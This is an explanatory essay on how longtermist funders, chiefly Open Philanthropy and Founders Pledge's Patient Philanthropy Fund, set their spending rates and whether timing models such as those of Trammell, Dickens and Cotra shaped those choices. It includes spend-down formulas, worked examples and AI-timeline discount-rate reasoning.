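# How Longtermist Funders Decide How Fast to Spend, and Whether Timing Models Have Influenced Them

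## What a spending rate is, who the funders are, and how to test a model's influence

Longtermism is the view that people who will live in the far future matter a great deal morally, and that much of philanthropy should therefore aim to improve their prospects. A longtermist might prefer a grant that slightly lowers the chance of human extinction to one that cures a known number of patients this year, because extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Many longtermist donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find how to do the most good with a given sum. One of these donors' main concerns is advanced AI, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work that people do.

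The larger of these donors own far more than they give away in a year, so each year they have to decide how much to spend and how much to leave invested. A funder's spending rate is the share of its capital that it gives away in a year. For example, a foundation that owns $1 billion and makes $50 million of grants in a year has a spending rate of 5%. Economists and others have built mathematical models, called timing models, that compute how much to spend each year to do the most good overall. It is hard to tell whether these models have ever affected how much funders spend, because funders also respond to share prices, the size of their staff and the wishes of the people whose money it is.

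### Spending now or waiting

A funder that invests $100 million at a return of 5% a year after inflation will have about $163 million in ten years, and will have had that time to learn which grants work. These two gains are the main reasons for patient philanthropy, the policy of investing most of one's money now to give much more later.

Early spending can earn a return too. A grant that trains the first twenty researchers in a field may lead to two hundred later, because the first twenty teach others. A funder that makes many grants also finds neglected people and ideas that it would not have found by waiting. Some grants also come too late to prevent harm. Cari Tuna, co-founder of the foundation Good Ventures, gave an example from global health in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* (2026): she and her advisers identified lead poisoning as a possible focus in 2019 but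 moved slowly, partly to wait for more data, while lead did children harm that no later grant could undo.

The need to learn can be a reason both to hold back and to give now. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, explained that Open Philanthropy, the organisation he co-founded to advise Good Ventures, limited its yearly budget to 5% of available capital because it still had so much to learn. But he also thought that giving substantially was the fastest practical way to build the staff and framework needed for that learning. Open Philanthropy ended up giving less than 5%.

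Diminishing returns explain why few funders would spend everything at once, even if they thought AGI was close. Each further dollar spent in the same period achieves less than the one before. A research group might use its first $1 million to hire the people it most wants and its next $1 million to hire people it could have done without. Open Philanthropy allowed for this when it ranked its past grants by sometimes ranking parts of a single grant separately, as it explained in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023).

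The funding bar is the lowest value per dollar at which a funder will still make a grant. For a given pool of applications, a lower bar means more grants and a higher spending rate, so choosing one largely determines the other. According to *Our planned allocation to GiveWell's recommendations*, Open Philanthropy's bar for global health was roughly 1,100x to 1,200x in July 2022 and later rose to slightly over 2,000x. Open Philanthropy values a year of healthy life at $100,000, so a bar of 2,000x requires a grant to save such a year for about $50. In 2023 it gave no comparable figure for its longtermist grants, because it defined that bar by comparison with particular past grants.

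In principle, a funder could find its bar by estimating how much good its last dollar will do, meaning the least valuable grant it expects ever to make. A grant is worth making today if it beats that last dollar; otherwise the money would do more good if saved. Karnofsky attempted this comparison in 2016. He imagined four ways saved money might find a use five times as good as the charities then recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. One was a large need for funds in a field such as AI risk. He gave each an independent chance of 10%, so the chance of at least one was 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Even if saved money achieved nothing otherwise, its expected value was 0.34 × 5 = 1.7 times that of a gift to those charities. He called this conclusion very tentative and unstable, and found it of little use for judging particular grants. He also declined to change the budget sharply because of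 it, since abrupt changes would make it hard for grantees and other donors to plan.

A discount rate is the yearly rate at which a model lowers the value of later results. In models of AI funding, it mostly represents the chance that a catastrophe or the arrival of AGI will make later spending useless. That chance depends on the funder's AI timelines, meaning its probabilities for when AGI will arrive. In 2016, Karnofsky wrote that he saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. Transformative AI is a concept similar to AGI that he defined by its effects on society. A 10% chance over twenty years is equivalent to a constant chance of about 0.5% a year, and a 50% chance of AGI within ten years is equivalent to about 6.7% a year.

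The gap between those two rates is enough to reverse the decision. If money earns 5% a year and becomes worthless when AGI arrives, a dollar held for ten years is worth $1.55 in expectation at the 0.5% rate and 81 cents at the 6.7% rate. Waiting breaks even when the chance of AGI within the ten years is about 39%. This calculation leaves out diminishing returns and any change in the quality of available grants, both of which a serious timing model has to include.

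### The arithmetic of spending down

A spend-down is a plan to give away all capital by a set date, for example within the donors' lifetimes. Cambridge Associates' *The Work of a Lifetime* (2023) dates the first American examples to 1890 and lists the Gates Foundation among prominent spend-downs. The same firm says that funds meant to keep or increase their purchasing power usually spend 4% to 5% a year.

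Let a fund start with capital C, earn a return r each year after inflation, and pay out the same sum S at the end of every year for T years. The last payment empties the fund exactly if the present value of all the payments equals C:

C = S/(1 + r) + S/(1 + r)² + … + S/(1 + r)^T

Summing the series and rearranging gives yearly spending as a share of the initial capital:

S/C = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−T)

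Take r = 5%. For twenty years, 1.05^−20 is about 0.377, and 0.05 / 0.623 is about 8.0%. For fifty years the result is about 5.5%. As T grows the share sinks towards 5%, and a fund that pays out less than 5% of its initial capital each year never runs out. (Open Philanthropy relied on these figures when it reset its longtermist budget after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.)

A $1 billion fund could give $80 million a year for twenty years or $55 million a year for fifty. Adding thirty years lowers annual giving by only about a third, because investment returns fund most of the later grants. The formula gives 13% for ten years and 23% for five. Cutting the horizon from fifty years to twenty therefore raises annual giving by a little under half, while cutting it from twenty to five nearly triples it. So a disagreement about whether AGI is five or twenty years away affects the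 budget much more than one about whether it is twenty or fifty years away.

These percentages are shares of the initial capital. Because the payment stays fixed while the fund shrinks, the twenty-year plan spends a growing share of the remaining money, from 8% in the first year to about 13% in the eleventh and 100% in the last. A funder that announces a percentage could mean a share of either the initial capital or the remaining money, so it helps to check which. The formula also assumes a steady return, but owners of technology shares and cryptocurrency have had volatile returns.

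### The funders

Open Philanthropy began in 2011 as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and became independent in 2017, according to the EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy* page. Its main funder is Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own. Tuna founded Good Ventures with her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana (GiveWell 2017). In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and its announcement repeated the couple's commitment to spend down the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes (Coefficient Giving 2025). That commitment rules out a perpetual fund, regardless of any timing model's results. By Tuna's 2026 interview with Stanford PACS, the couple had given away more than $5 billion across all causes.

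The FTX Future Fund lasted less than a year. It was part of the FTX Foundation, whose money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the FTX exchange. At its launch, the fund planned to distribute at least $100 million in 2022 and said it could in principle deploy up to $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022). The foundation shut down in November 2022, when the exchange collapsed (EA Forum, *FTX Foundation*).

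Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, gives as an individual. He made his first fortune from Skype and then invested in technology start-ups, including the AI company DeepMind. By 2020 he held most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency, he told Kahn (2020) in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*.

The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017. It collected donations and passed them on, often as small grants to individuals. It had no fortune of its own, and most of its managers also did other work. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) announced its closure. A fund like this has less to decide about when to spend, because it can hold back only what its donors give.

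The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, makes grants and runs its own campaigns against catastrophic risks. Its largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who made a major gift in 2021. According to the institute's *Finances* page, part of that gift serves as an endowment, and in 2025 the institute drew on such funds to cover the gap between its income and its spending of $46.2 million.

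### Three tests of influence

The claim that a timing model changed a funder's decision is causal, so it needs more evidence than a resemblance between the model's output and the funder's budget. Three questions help to check it.

*Did the model exist before the decision?* A model that nobody had built when the funder chose its budget cannot have shaped the choice. Public dates can mislead here, because authors may show drafts to funders long before publication, and funders may settle a budget months before they announce it. Passing this test shows only that influence was possible.

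*Did the funder say that it used the model?* A statement is most useful when the funder names the model and the number that changed because of it. A remark that research "informed our thinking" is weak evidence, because it is easy to make and makes the funder look careful. Denials also count as evidence. In early 2025 a reader asked Tallinn whether he had a plan for the end of his giving in light of his AI timelines. He replied in the comments on *jaan tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview* (2025) that he had "no plan" because his timelines were quite uncertain.

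*Did the decision differ from what asset prices, staff numbers and the donors' wishes would have produced anyway?* Most apparent cases of influence probably fail this test. If a foundation always spends 5% of its assets and those assets double from $10 billion to $20 billion, its grants rise from $500 million to $1 billion with no change of policy. A model published that year in support of more spending could appear to have caused the increase. Open Philanthropy's assets fell by about a third after the end of 2021, and it gave this as a reason for more cautious spending on global health. When Coefficient Giving later renewed its support for GiveWell's recommendations, GiveWell reported that the decision rested partly on Good Ventures' preferences and its increased assets. Staff numbers can also limit spending, as when Open Philanthropy fell short of its own 5% budget in 2016. The informative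 cases are those where the model supported one change in spending and circumstances favoured the opposite, or where the spending rate changed and not just the dollar amount.

The order of events can show that a funder used a model to rationalise a decision it had already made. The funder commits to a budget for other reasons, later learns of a model with a matching result, and then publicly cites that model as the basis for the budget. Another sign is that someone has picked the inputs to fit. This is easy to do with the spend-down formula. A funder that already gives away 8% a year can derive that figure from a sixteen-year horizon at a 3% return, twenty years at 5%, or thirty-one years at 7%. Changes in the inputs provide a further test. If its AI timelines shorten, a funder that relies on its model will revise the budget, while one that wanted only a justification will leave the budget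 alone or find new inputs that support it.

A model may have been used even if there is no public evidence of it. Private donors don't have to explain their decisions, and much of the relevant work is never shared outside the organisation that did it. Open Philanthropy said in early 2023 that it had seen a number of attempts to estimate the value per dollar of present and future grants, and that none had yet given it reason to depart from its informal judgement. Without that statement, outsiders might not have known that the attempts existed or that they had not changed anything. Models can also have an indirect influence. A grantmaker who once spent a month on a spreadsheet may apply its lessons to later decisions without mentioning it. Open Philanthropy has published long accounts of how it sets its budgets, so a model's absence from those accounts is fair evidence that it played little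 part, but the same absence is much weaker evidence for a donor who publishes little beyond yearly totals.

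## 2020–2021: the case for waiting and the models behind it

Researchers on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably lasting disaster, began studying timing several years before 2020, starting with labour rather than money. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, asked when an hour of work does the most good. He thought that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what will help against it. Someone who works for ten years on one approach to AI safety may later discover that it was the wrong approach, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord found it quite plausible that such early research has less than a tenth of the value it would have later. But he thought that training people, recruiting others and correcting a movement's course could be worth ten times more early than late, because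 the benefits last or multiply. He expected most AI risk to lie 25 to 35 years away, so he recommended building capacity first and leaving most research on specific risks to later decades.

Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) gave a reason to do more AI safety research early. If AI comes soon, only the few people already working on its safety can help. Because returns diminish, each extra hour of their work counts for more than it would if AI came late and many people had decades to work on the problem. He compared work aimed at AI arriving within twenty years with work aimed at AI arriving in twenty to seventy years by multiplying three ratios: the relative likelihood of early AI, how much better researchers could target work on it, and how much more work the later problem would eventually receive. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied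 guesses with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplying these made work on early AI about 3.3 times as valuable, even though early AI was less than a quarter as likely. But when Cotton-Barratt assumed that all work attracts proportionally more work afterwards, work on late AI came out about 50% more valuable. The guesses varied a lot (from 1.4 to 30 for the last ratio), and he took the results only as a sign that early scenarios might deserve more attention.

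Neither paper tells a funder what share of its capital to spend.

### Trammell's argument for waiting

Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, became the main advocate of patient philanthropy. His argument depends on pure time preference, which means valuing a benefit less only because it comes later. Most people have some pure time preference, but a donor who thinks people's welfare matters equally whenever they live has none. Such a donor may still discount the future for other reasons, such as the chance of extinction.

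Other people's impatience helps set the returns a patient donor can earn. *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (RPTP is the "rate of pure time preference") gives an example in which investments return 7% a year and investors discount their own future welfare by 2% a year. These investors are willing to save at that return if the cost of producing a given amount of welfare rises by only 5% a year. A donor with no time preference who waits a year then has 7% more money but faces 5% higher costs, and so does about 2% more good.

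80,000 Hours introduced Trammell's ideas to a wider audience in *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to do far more good*, using the example that $1,000 invested at 5% a year becomes $17 million in 200 years. But if the world grows richer over those 200 years, helping someone will also cost more, so the return that matters is the one left after subtracting the rise in that cost. At a net gain of 2% a year, a century of waiting multiplies the good done by about seven, which is still a lot but far less than the growth of the money.

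Trammell then studied several funders who care about the same cause but discount the future at different rates, first in Trammell (2020), *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, and more fully in Trammell (2024), *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*. In the simplest equilibrium, the less patient funder spends its whole fortune first, and the patient one spends nothing until that money has gone. The patient funder thinks the cause gets too much money now and will get too little later, so each of its dollars does more good if it waits. Even a tiny difference in discount rates is enough to separate their spending completely. The impatient funder also gains by moving first, because it can spend even faster, knowing that the patient funder will pay for the later years.

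### The spending-rate formula

The case of a single funder is simpler, and its solution has become the standard formula for a spending rate. Let C be the funder's capital, r the yearly return on it, δ (delta) the discount rate, and x the amount spent in a year. Suppose this spending does good proportional to x^(1 − η)/(1 − η), or to ln x when η = 1, where η (eta) measures how fast returns diminish. The next dollar does good proportional to x^(−η), so with η = 1.5, doubling a year's budget lowers the value of the next dollar by about 65%.

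On the best schedule, the funder can't gain by moving a dollar from one year to another. A dollar spent today does x₀^(−η) of good. The same dollar invested for t years becomes e^(rt) dollars, each of which does x_t^(−η) of good, and the funder counts that good at e^(−δt) of its full value. The two options must be equal:

x₀^(−η) = e^((r − δ)t) × x_t^(−η)

It follows that spending changes at a constant yearly rate g:

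x_t = x₀ × e^(gt), with g = (r − δ)/η

The present value of all future spending must also equal the capital. Summing over an infinite future gives C = x₀/(r − g), as long as r is greater than g. The spending rate is therefore

x₀/C = r − g = (δ + (η − 1)r) / η

Capital grows or shrinks at the same rate as spending, so the funder spends the same share every year. With r = 5% and η = 1.5, the formula gives these results:

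| Discount rate δ | Spending rate | Yearly change in the fund |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.0% | +3.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 10% | 8.3% | −3.3% |

Trammell proves the same result for a household that pays for its own consumption, writing γ instead of η. Michael Dickens's *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* (2020) credits the original 1928 result to the economist Frank Ramsey and this form of it to Trammell. The formula requires a constant, certain return, a constant discount rate, no new income and no end date. It also requires δ to be greater than r(1 − η). That always holds when returns diminish as fast as in the table, but with η = 0.5 and a 5% return it fails for any δ up to 2.5%. No best schedule exists in that case, because a lower positive spending rate always beats a higher one, but never spending anything is the worst choice.

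A lone funder with η = 1.5 and no discounting should still spend 1.7% a year, so the advice to spend nothing for a long time depends on how other donors behave as well as on patience. Suppose an impatient funder has $900 million and a discount rate of 5%, and a patient one has $100 million and a rate of 0.5%. In Trammell's model, the patient funder waits about 53 years, by which time it owns about $1.4 billion. If the two start with equal fortunes, it waits about 18 years. In 2021 Trammell considered an extreme version in which patient donors invest for centuries, until they own a substantial share of the world's wealth. His model also has other equilibria, some of which both funders prefer, so donors who can coordinate don't have to divide the years between them so sharply.

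### AGI as a discount rate

A donor with no pure time preference can still have a high discount rate, δ. If AGI or a catastrophe would make later grants useless, its yearly probability adds to δ just as impatience does. At the 0.5% a year implied by Karnofsky's 2016 estimate, the spending rate is 2.0%. At the 6.7% implied by an even chance of AGI within ten years, it is about 6.1%. Under the formula, a donor should run the fund down rather than grow it once δ exceeds the assumed 5% return on investments. Someone can therefore accept all of Trammell's argument about impatience and still reach the opposite conclusion about spending, just because they expect AGI sooner.

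With several funders, the effect depends on which of them come to expect AGI soon. If only the patient funder does, it becomes the less patient of the two and should spend first. If both add a yearly 5% chance of AGI to their discount rates, the rates still differ, so the patient funder still waits. In the example with $900 million and $100 million, its wait falls from 53 years to about 29. At 5% a year, there is about a three-in-four chance that AGI arrives within those 29 years, before the patient funder has spent anything. Waiting is still optimal in the model because the larger funder is already paying for the early years. That seems a weak reason to hold back if today's donors are spending too little on AI risk even by their own standards.

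Treating AGI as a discount rate also has a more basic problem. The formula values each year's spending separately, as if its benefits were used up that year. But AI safety research accumulates, and a result from 2021 may still matter in 2035. The arrival of AGI ends the useful life of later grants, but it is also when much of the benefit of earlier ones comes, so what counts is how much useful work exists by then.

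The probability of AGI is not constant either. A funder who thinks it is very low for the next ten years and high for the ten after that may do best to save at first and spend heavily just before the dangerous period. The formula also takes δ as given, though grants might lower the risk or delay AGI. Money may keep its value after AGI, and a donor who expects a good outcome might want to have some left to spend then. Dickens dealt with some of these problems in 2021, and Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a more detailed model of spending on AI safety in 2022.

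### Dickens's model of AI timelines

Dickens, an independent researcher, wanted to use mathematics to test the common intuition that donors should spend faster on AI safety if AGI is near. He didn't trust the intuition alone because people are bad at judging how investment growth, extinction risk and research productivity interact.

In his model, all donors to AI safety act as one and start with a fixed amount of capital. Every ten years, for two centuries, they choose how much to spend on safety research and how much to leave invested. AGI arrives at an unknown date. If the research done by then is enough, humanity survives and the donors can spend what remains of their money on other good things. If it isn't enough, everyone dies and the remaining money achieves nothing. The plan has to maximise the following sum over all decades t:

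Σ (chance that AGI arrives in decade t) × (chance that the research done so far is enough) × ln(capital left)

Spending raises the second term and lowers the third. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the leftover money adds the same amount of value. Dickens modeled both the date of AGI and the amount of research needed with log-normal distributions, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. A log-normal distribution has a long upper tail, so AGI might take 300 years even if the median guess is 30. It also means that the longer donors have waited for AGI, the longer they should expect to keep waiting.

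In Dickens's model, the best spending rate is higher when AGI is expected sooner. Dickens took a median date of about 2050 from surveys of experts. With that date, the best plan is to spend little or nothing while AGI is very unlikely to arrive within the decade, then about 30% of capital per decade, or 3% a year, once the median date is a few decades away. The rate falls again if the median date passes without AGI. If the median is a hundred years away, the best plan is to spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year. If it is only ten years away, the best rate is still only 5% a year in the first decade, and 1% to 2% a year after that.

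The 5% ceiling seems to depend heavily on how useful money is after AGI. In an earlier draft, Dickens gave leftover capital no value and simply minimised the chance of extinction. The donors in that model spent a much larger percentage each decade, and under some conditions 100% of the budget at a certain point. Dickens dropped that version because it made the answer trivial, since donors should obviously spend a lot on safety research if nothing else is worth buying. But a donor who thinks money will be nearly useless after AGI, either because everyone is dead or because everyone is rich, has good reason to prefer the dropped version and so can't take 5% as an upper limit.

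Dickens called his model a toy model and said it was not correct. He listed its unrealistic assumptions, including that donors can instantly turn any sum into research, that only one extinction event is possible, and that all donors agree. He allowed a decision only every ten years because yearly decisions gave his software too many variables to handle. A year earlier, he had tried models in which the danger recurs in every period, which he found more realistic but could not solve. He chose the toy model partly because he could compute an answer.

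When a reader asked about labour instead of money, Dickens changed a few inputs. He assumed that donors had 1% of the workforce they would need and that recruiting and training made it grow by 20% a year. With AGI expected around 2050, the best plan put everyone into capacity-building until 2050, then moved about 30% of each decade's labour to research. This resembles Ord's advice from 2014, although Dickens was not sure he had modelled labour correctly. The same reader doubted that the model described how the largest funder, Open Philanthropy, behaved. The reader thought it decided how much to save based on whether it could find good projects, not on its AI timelines. Dickens replied that the best spending rate would still matter if capacity could grow later, and he thought there was a more than 50% chance that longtermists were spending too slowly.

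### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

One organisation, Founders Pledge, created a fund based on the case for waiting. Founders Pledge is a charity that advises entrepreneurs who have promised to give away part of their wealth. In January 2020, it announced that it was considering a fund that might hold its members' donations for centuries or even millennia (Hoeijmakers, 2020, *Long-term investment fund at Founders Pledge*). It completed a study of the idea that October and launched the Patient Philanthropy Fund in November 2021.

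Founders Pledge's *Investing to give report* (2020) compared giving $1 million now with investing it in shares and giving it ten years later. The comparison multiplied three factors:

impact in ten years / impact now = financial returns × persistence × change in cost-effectiveness

Persistence is the extent to which the money will still reach high-impact causes after ten years. The change in cost-effectiveness depends mostly on exogenous learning, the study's term for discoveries about how to do good that others will make whether or not the donor gives now. The authors estimated the factors from past returns and a survey of experts. They concluded that waiting had a 70% chance of doing more good, and that on average it would do nine times as much.

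That average is very uncertain. The 90% interval ran from a tenth to almost forty times the impact of giving now, and Founders Pledge warned against taking the precise results too seriously. In a typical case, waiting was better because the money doubled (before inflation). The ninefold average came mainly from the chance that someone would discover far better uses for money within ten years. Most of the surveyed experts expected learning to outweigh the effect of more donors entering the field, but Founders Pledge acknowledged weaknesses in the survey's method and sample.

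The fund invests its donations in a global share index. It makes one or more small grants a year, worth less than 1% of its assets, to stay in practice at grantmaking. It saves the rest for an extraordinary need or opportunity, a policy that Founders Pledge calls "watch then pounce". A committee of five, including Trammell, decides on grants, and Founders Pledge pays the running costs. The fund should become an independent charity when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it has at least $10 million by then.

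The Patient Philanthropy Fund began with $1 million from its first supporters. According to Founders Pledge's *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024), it had grown to about $2.6 million after three years, and its managers hoped to reach $10 million within a couple more. By 2026 it held $3.2 million, according to Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* page. Good Ventures' founders have given away more than a thousand times that amount. By the end of 2025 the fund had made four grants, worth about $12,000 in total. The latest was $5,393, roughly 0.2% of the fund, to METR, an organisation that measures how capable AI systems are.

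### Objections to waiting

A fund that lasts for centuries may come to be controlled by people who don't share its founders' aims. Dickens treated this value drift as a significant part of the discount rate, alongside extinction, confiscation, economic collapse and changes in the opportunities to give. If it adds two percentage points to a δ of 0.5%, the formula's spending rate rises from 2.0% to 3.3%. Founders Pledge replied that good design removes most of the danger, for example by legally obliging a fund to give its money to charity. In its model, persistence had the least influence of the three factors. But the model covered only ten years, and future trustees who are legally obliged to give to charity could still choose poorly among charities.

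Governments might also take the money or force the fund to spend it. In the United States, foundations must already pay out at least 5% of their assets a year, and in June 2021 Senators Angus King and Charles Grassley introduced a bill to impose payout requirements on donor-advised funds, which are accounts that hold money for later charitable giving. Trammell showed that when most of the money for a cause belongs to impatient donors, a minimum spending rate can be almost as bad for a small patient funder as losing its whole fortune, because it has to spend in the years when its money does the least good. To protect against loss of ownership, Founders Pledge suggested that a fund be legally separate from the organization.

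History offers some encouragement for long-term funds. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be held in funds that would make their final payout 200 years after his death. Both funds survived, and in 1990 they were worth $5 million and $2.3 million. But identical gifts grew to very different amounts, and funds that failed are less likely to be cited as examples. *Long-term investment fund at Founders Pledge* lists other long-lived institutions its author hoped to study, including the Nobel Foundation, university trusts and Islamic charitable endowments.

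For AI funders, a more pressing objection is that the best opportunities come early and that giving can compound too, perhaps faster than the stock market. Early grants may also speed up the learning that makes waiting attractive. One reader of *Investing to give*, the EA Forum version of the study, asked why donors who expect valuable insights shouldn't pay for them now. Founders Pledge agreed that the case for funding such research was strong. It had deliberately left "investment-like" grants out of its model and accepted that they could in principle match or beat financial returns, even over the long term. The ninefold figure therefore compares waiting only with grants that don't build up money or people for later use, whereas much of what donors could fund in AI safety around 2020 was meant to build up people.

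### Did a model create the fund?

Influence was possible by the first of the three tests, since Trammell's work and the October 2020 study both preceded the launch. But Hoeijmakers proposed the fund nine months before the study appeared, and already thought a well-run fund of this kind was likely to be among the best giving opportunities for longtermists. The study may have confirmed a plan its authors already favoured, though they did present the decision as open and published the reasons for and against it.

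The fund passes the second test more clearly than most philanthropic spending decisions could. Founders Pledge wrote in 2024 that it had launched the fund on the basis of the study, and it credits Trammell's research on its website with inspiring its own work on patient giving. But the study's numerical model was not Trammell's. It compared two dates and did not compute a yearly budget, so it isn't a timing model in the full sense. The study's argument about other people's impatience was a theoretical point and not part of the calculation.

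On the third test, neither share prices nor a shortage of staff would explain why a fund keeps nearly all its money by default. Founders Pledge had set up funds for global health and climate change in 2020, and it could have made another ordinary grantmaking fund. It needed an argument for waiting instead, and it already had Trammell's. The fund's actual rules have other explanations. When a reader asked about the growth targets, the reply under *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* called them somewhat arbitrary and gave practical reasons: $1 million seemed achievable, $10 million was enough to begin investing in private companies, and $100 million was enough for a fund to cover its own costs. The 1% limit on yearly grants is meant to build a track record, and it is lower than the 1.7% that the formula gives for a lone funder with no discounting.

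The policy also did not change when AI timelines shortened. In 2024 Founders Pledge acknowledged that experts now expected advanced AI sooner and that some donors were reconsidering patience. It advised worried donors to split their money between the patient fund and its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which spends on current threats. Keeping the policy is defensible for a fund of $3 million, whose money matters most if AGI comes late and larger donors have already spent theirs. But a funder that used the formula to set its budget would have had to recalculate that budget. Trammell's reasoning very probably helped create the fund, but no equation seems to have determined how much it spends.

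The largest funders knew of this work too. Founders Pledge thanked Karnofsky for contributing to its study, and Trammell thanked researchers at Open Philanthropy for comments on his paper. But Founders Pledge limited its advice to individual donors and said the advice was less valid for budgets above $100 million, where one funder's spending changes how much good the next dollar does. Open Philanthropy had billions to allocate, so it needed its own model.

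## 2020–2022: Open Philanthropy's own attempts to model when to spend

Open Philanthropy split most of its giving among three worldviews, its term for broad positions on what matters and how to make progress on it. One was longtermism, and the other two focused on helping people and animals alive today or soon. Between 2020 and 2022, its staff tried to estimate the value of future grants for longtermism and, separately, for global health. Both efforts used the idea of a last dollar, but only the global health one produced a spending rate.

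### The last longtermist dollar

Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, described its effort to model when to spend its longtermist funding in 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, an interview published in early 2021. To compare today's grants with its last one, a funder needs some idea of what that last grant will be.

In global health, GiveWell's recommended charities were an obvious candidate because they could take hundreds of millions of dollars a year without becoming much less effective. Longtermists had nothing comparable. Cotra said that some of their priority causes had only about ten people working on them, and that most of the effort went into persuading potential grantees that the work was reasonable to do at all. So she looked at research and development to speed up the response to new pathogens, which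 could plausibly absorb billions.

Cotra divided the cost of such a programme, in billions of dollars, by the small share of existential risk it might remove, and got about $200 trillion per world saved. At that price, lowering the chance of an existential catastrophe by one in 10,000 costs $20 billion. She considered this estimate conservative and thought that work on AI risk was more cost-effective at the time.

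$200 trillion per world works out to $25,000 for each of the eight billion people now alive. Open Philanthropy estimated in 2021 that a charity at GiveWell's margin could save a young child's life for about $6,000 to $7,000. The pathogen research therefore looks less cost-effective than GiveWell's charities if only people now alive count, but far more cost-effective if future generations count too.

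The figure was too low to be much use as a funding bar. A $1 million grant clears it by lowering existential risk by one in 200 million. Nobody can measure an effect that small, and a grantmaker who thinks an AI safety project might help at all will struggle to argue that it falls short. A funder can also use a lower bound only to reject weak grants, on the grounds that something better will be available later. To justify spending faster, the funder has to know that today's grants do more good per dollar than its last dollar actually will, and that may be much more than the bound.

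Cotra asked a narrower question, which was whether longtermists could put all of the money to good use if they received it. She was already confident that the near-term side could. Her question was more about how to divide money between worldviews than how fast to spend it. In *AMA*, an online question session in early 2021, she was still working out what the last longtermist dollar would buy. The subject came up again in a later 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, which covered "money pits", cost-effective projects that could absorb a lot of funding.

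### What the timelines research was for

Cotra's larger project in these years was *Forecasting Transformative AI With Biological Anchors*, one of the worldview investigations meant to help Open Philanthropy decide how much money each worldview should get. She asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model with 2020 algorithms, using comparisons to biology, such as to the human brain, to narrow the range. She then projected how quickly algorithms would improve, how quickly chips would get cheaper and how much someone would be willing to pay for training. She estimated a 12% to 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a 70% to 80% chance this century, with a median of 2055.

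Open Philanthropy began the project because it expected its budget to grow and wanted to know which worldviews and causes should get most of the new money. By early 2019 it hoped to raise its giving to a peak level that would let Moskovitz and Tuna give away their fortune within their lifetimes. Karnofsky's 2016 estimate had helped make AI a priority, but it rested on conversations with advisers. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AI timelines seemed the most urgent of the empirical questions that could affect where the budget went. When her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added "when and how much", she agreed, then went on to talk about which tactics to fund within AI. The timelines may have had some bearing on the pace of spending, but Open Philanthropy already hoped to spend more because its donors wanted to spend down.

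The forecast of transformative AI by 2036 could have been converted into a discount rate. A 12% to 15% chance over the sixteen years from 2020 is equivalent to 0.8% to 1.0% a year. Before the project, Cotra's guess had been 20% to 25%, equivalent to 1.4% to 1.8% a year. With a 5% return and η = 1.5, this change lowers the spending rate given by the standard formula from between 2.6% and 2.9% to between 2.2% and 2.3%. Open Philanthropy, however, was planning to give more. Cotra came away more worried even though her probability had fallen, because the forecast made transformative AI feel more real to her.

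Open Philanthropy also didn't use a formula to divide money between worldviews. Cotra described three approaches: give each worldview a share that matches how plausible it seems, give everything to the one with the most at stake, or imagine the worldviews as people and follow the deal they would have made before they knew the facts. She favoured some mix of these. By the time of the interview, staff were moving towards ten or twenty smaller groups of grants. They estimated each group's value per dollar in units specific to that group, then debated qualities that were hard to measure, such as how quickly a grantmaker would learn that a grant had failed.

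### A spending rate for global health

Until 2021, Open Philanthropy followed a simpler rule for giving to GiveWell's charities. Its *2018 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities* (2018) explains that it assumed 10% of its capital would eventually go to "straightforward charity". Half of this was a fixed 5% of each year's giving. The other half was flexible, and GiveWell advised on when to spend it. In 2018, GiveWell aimed to spend that half within fifteen years and recommended grants of $64 million for the year.

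In *Technical updates to our global health and wellbeing cause prioritization framework*, Favaloro and Berger (2021) announced a more ambitious model that computed how to spread spending over time on opportunities like GiveWell's top charities. Open Philanthropy reported that, with a spend-down target of about fifty years, the best rate was around 9% a year of the assets it expected to give to such charities. This was much faster than its past pace.

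The reasoning resembles the last-dollar rule. Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022*, imagine a list of every possible grant for the next fifty years, ranked by value per dollar after allowing for investment returns. The funder works down the list until its money runs out, and the value per dollar of the last grant it funds is the minimum for all the others. Nobody could write such a list, so Open Philanthropy used a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs.

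Some of those inputs favour spending early. Child mortality and poverty are falling, so the cheapest ways to save lives will become scarcer, and new funders may take up some of the opportunities that remain. Investment returns and further research favour waiting. Open Philanthropy listed these as examples of the factors in its simulation, and did not include AGI among the examples.

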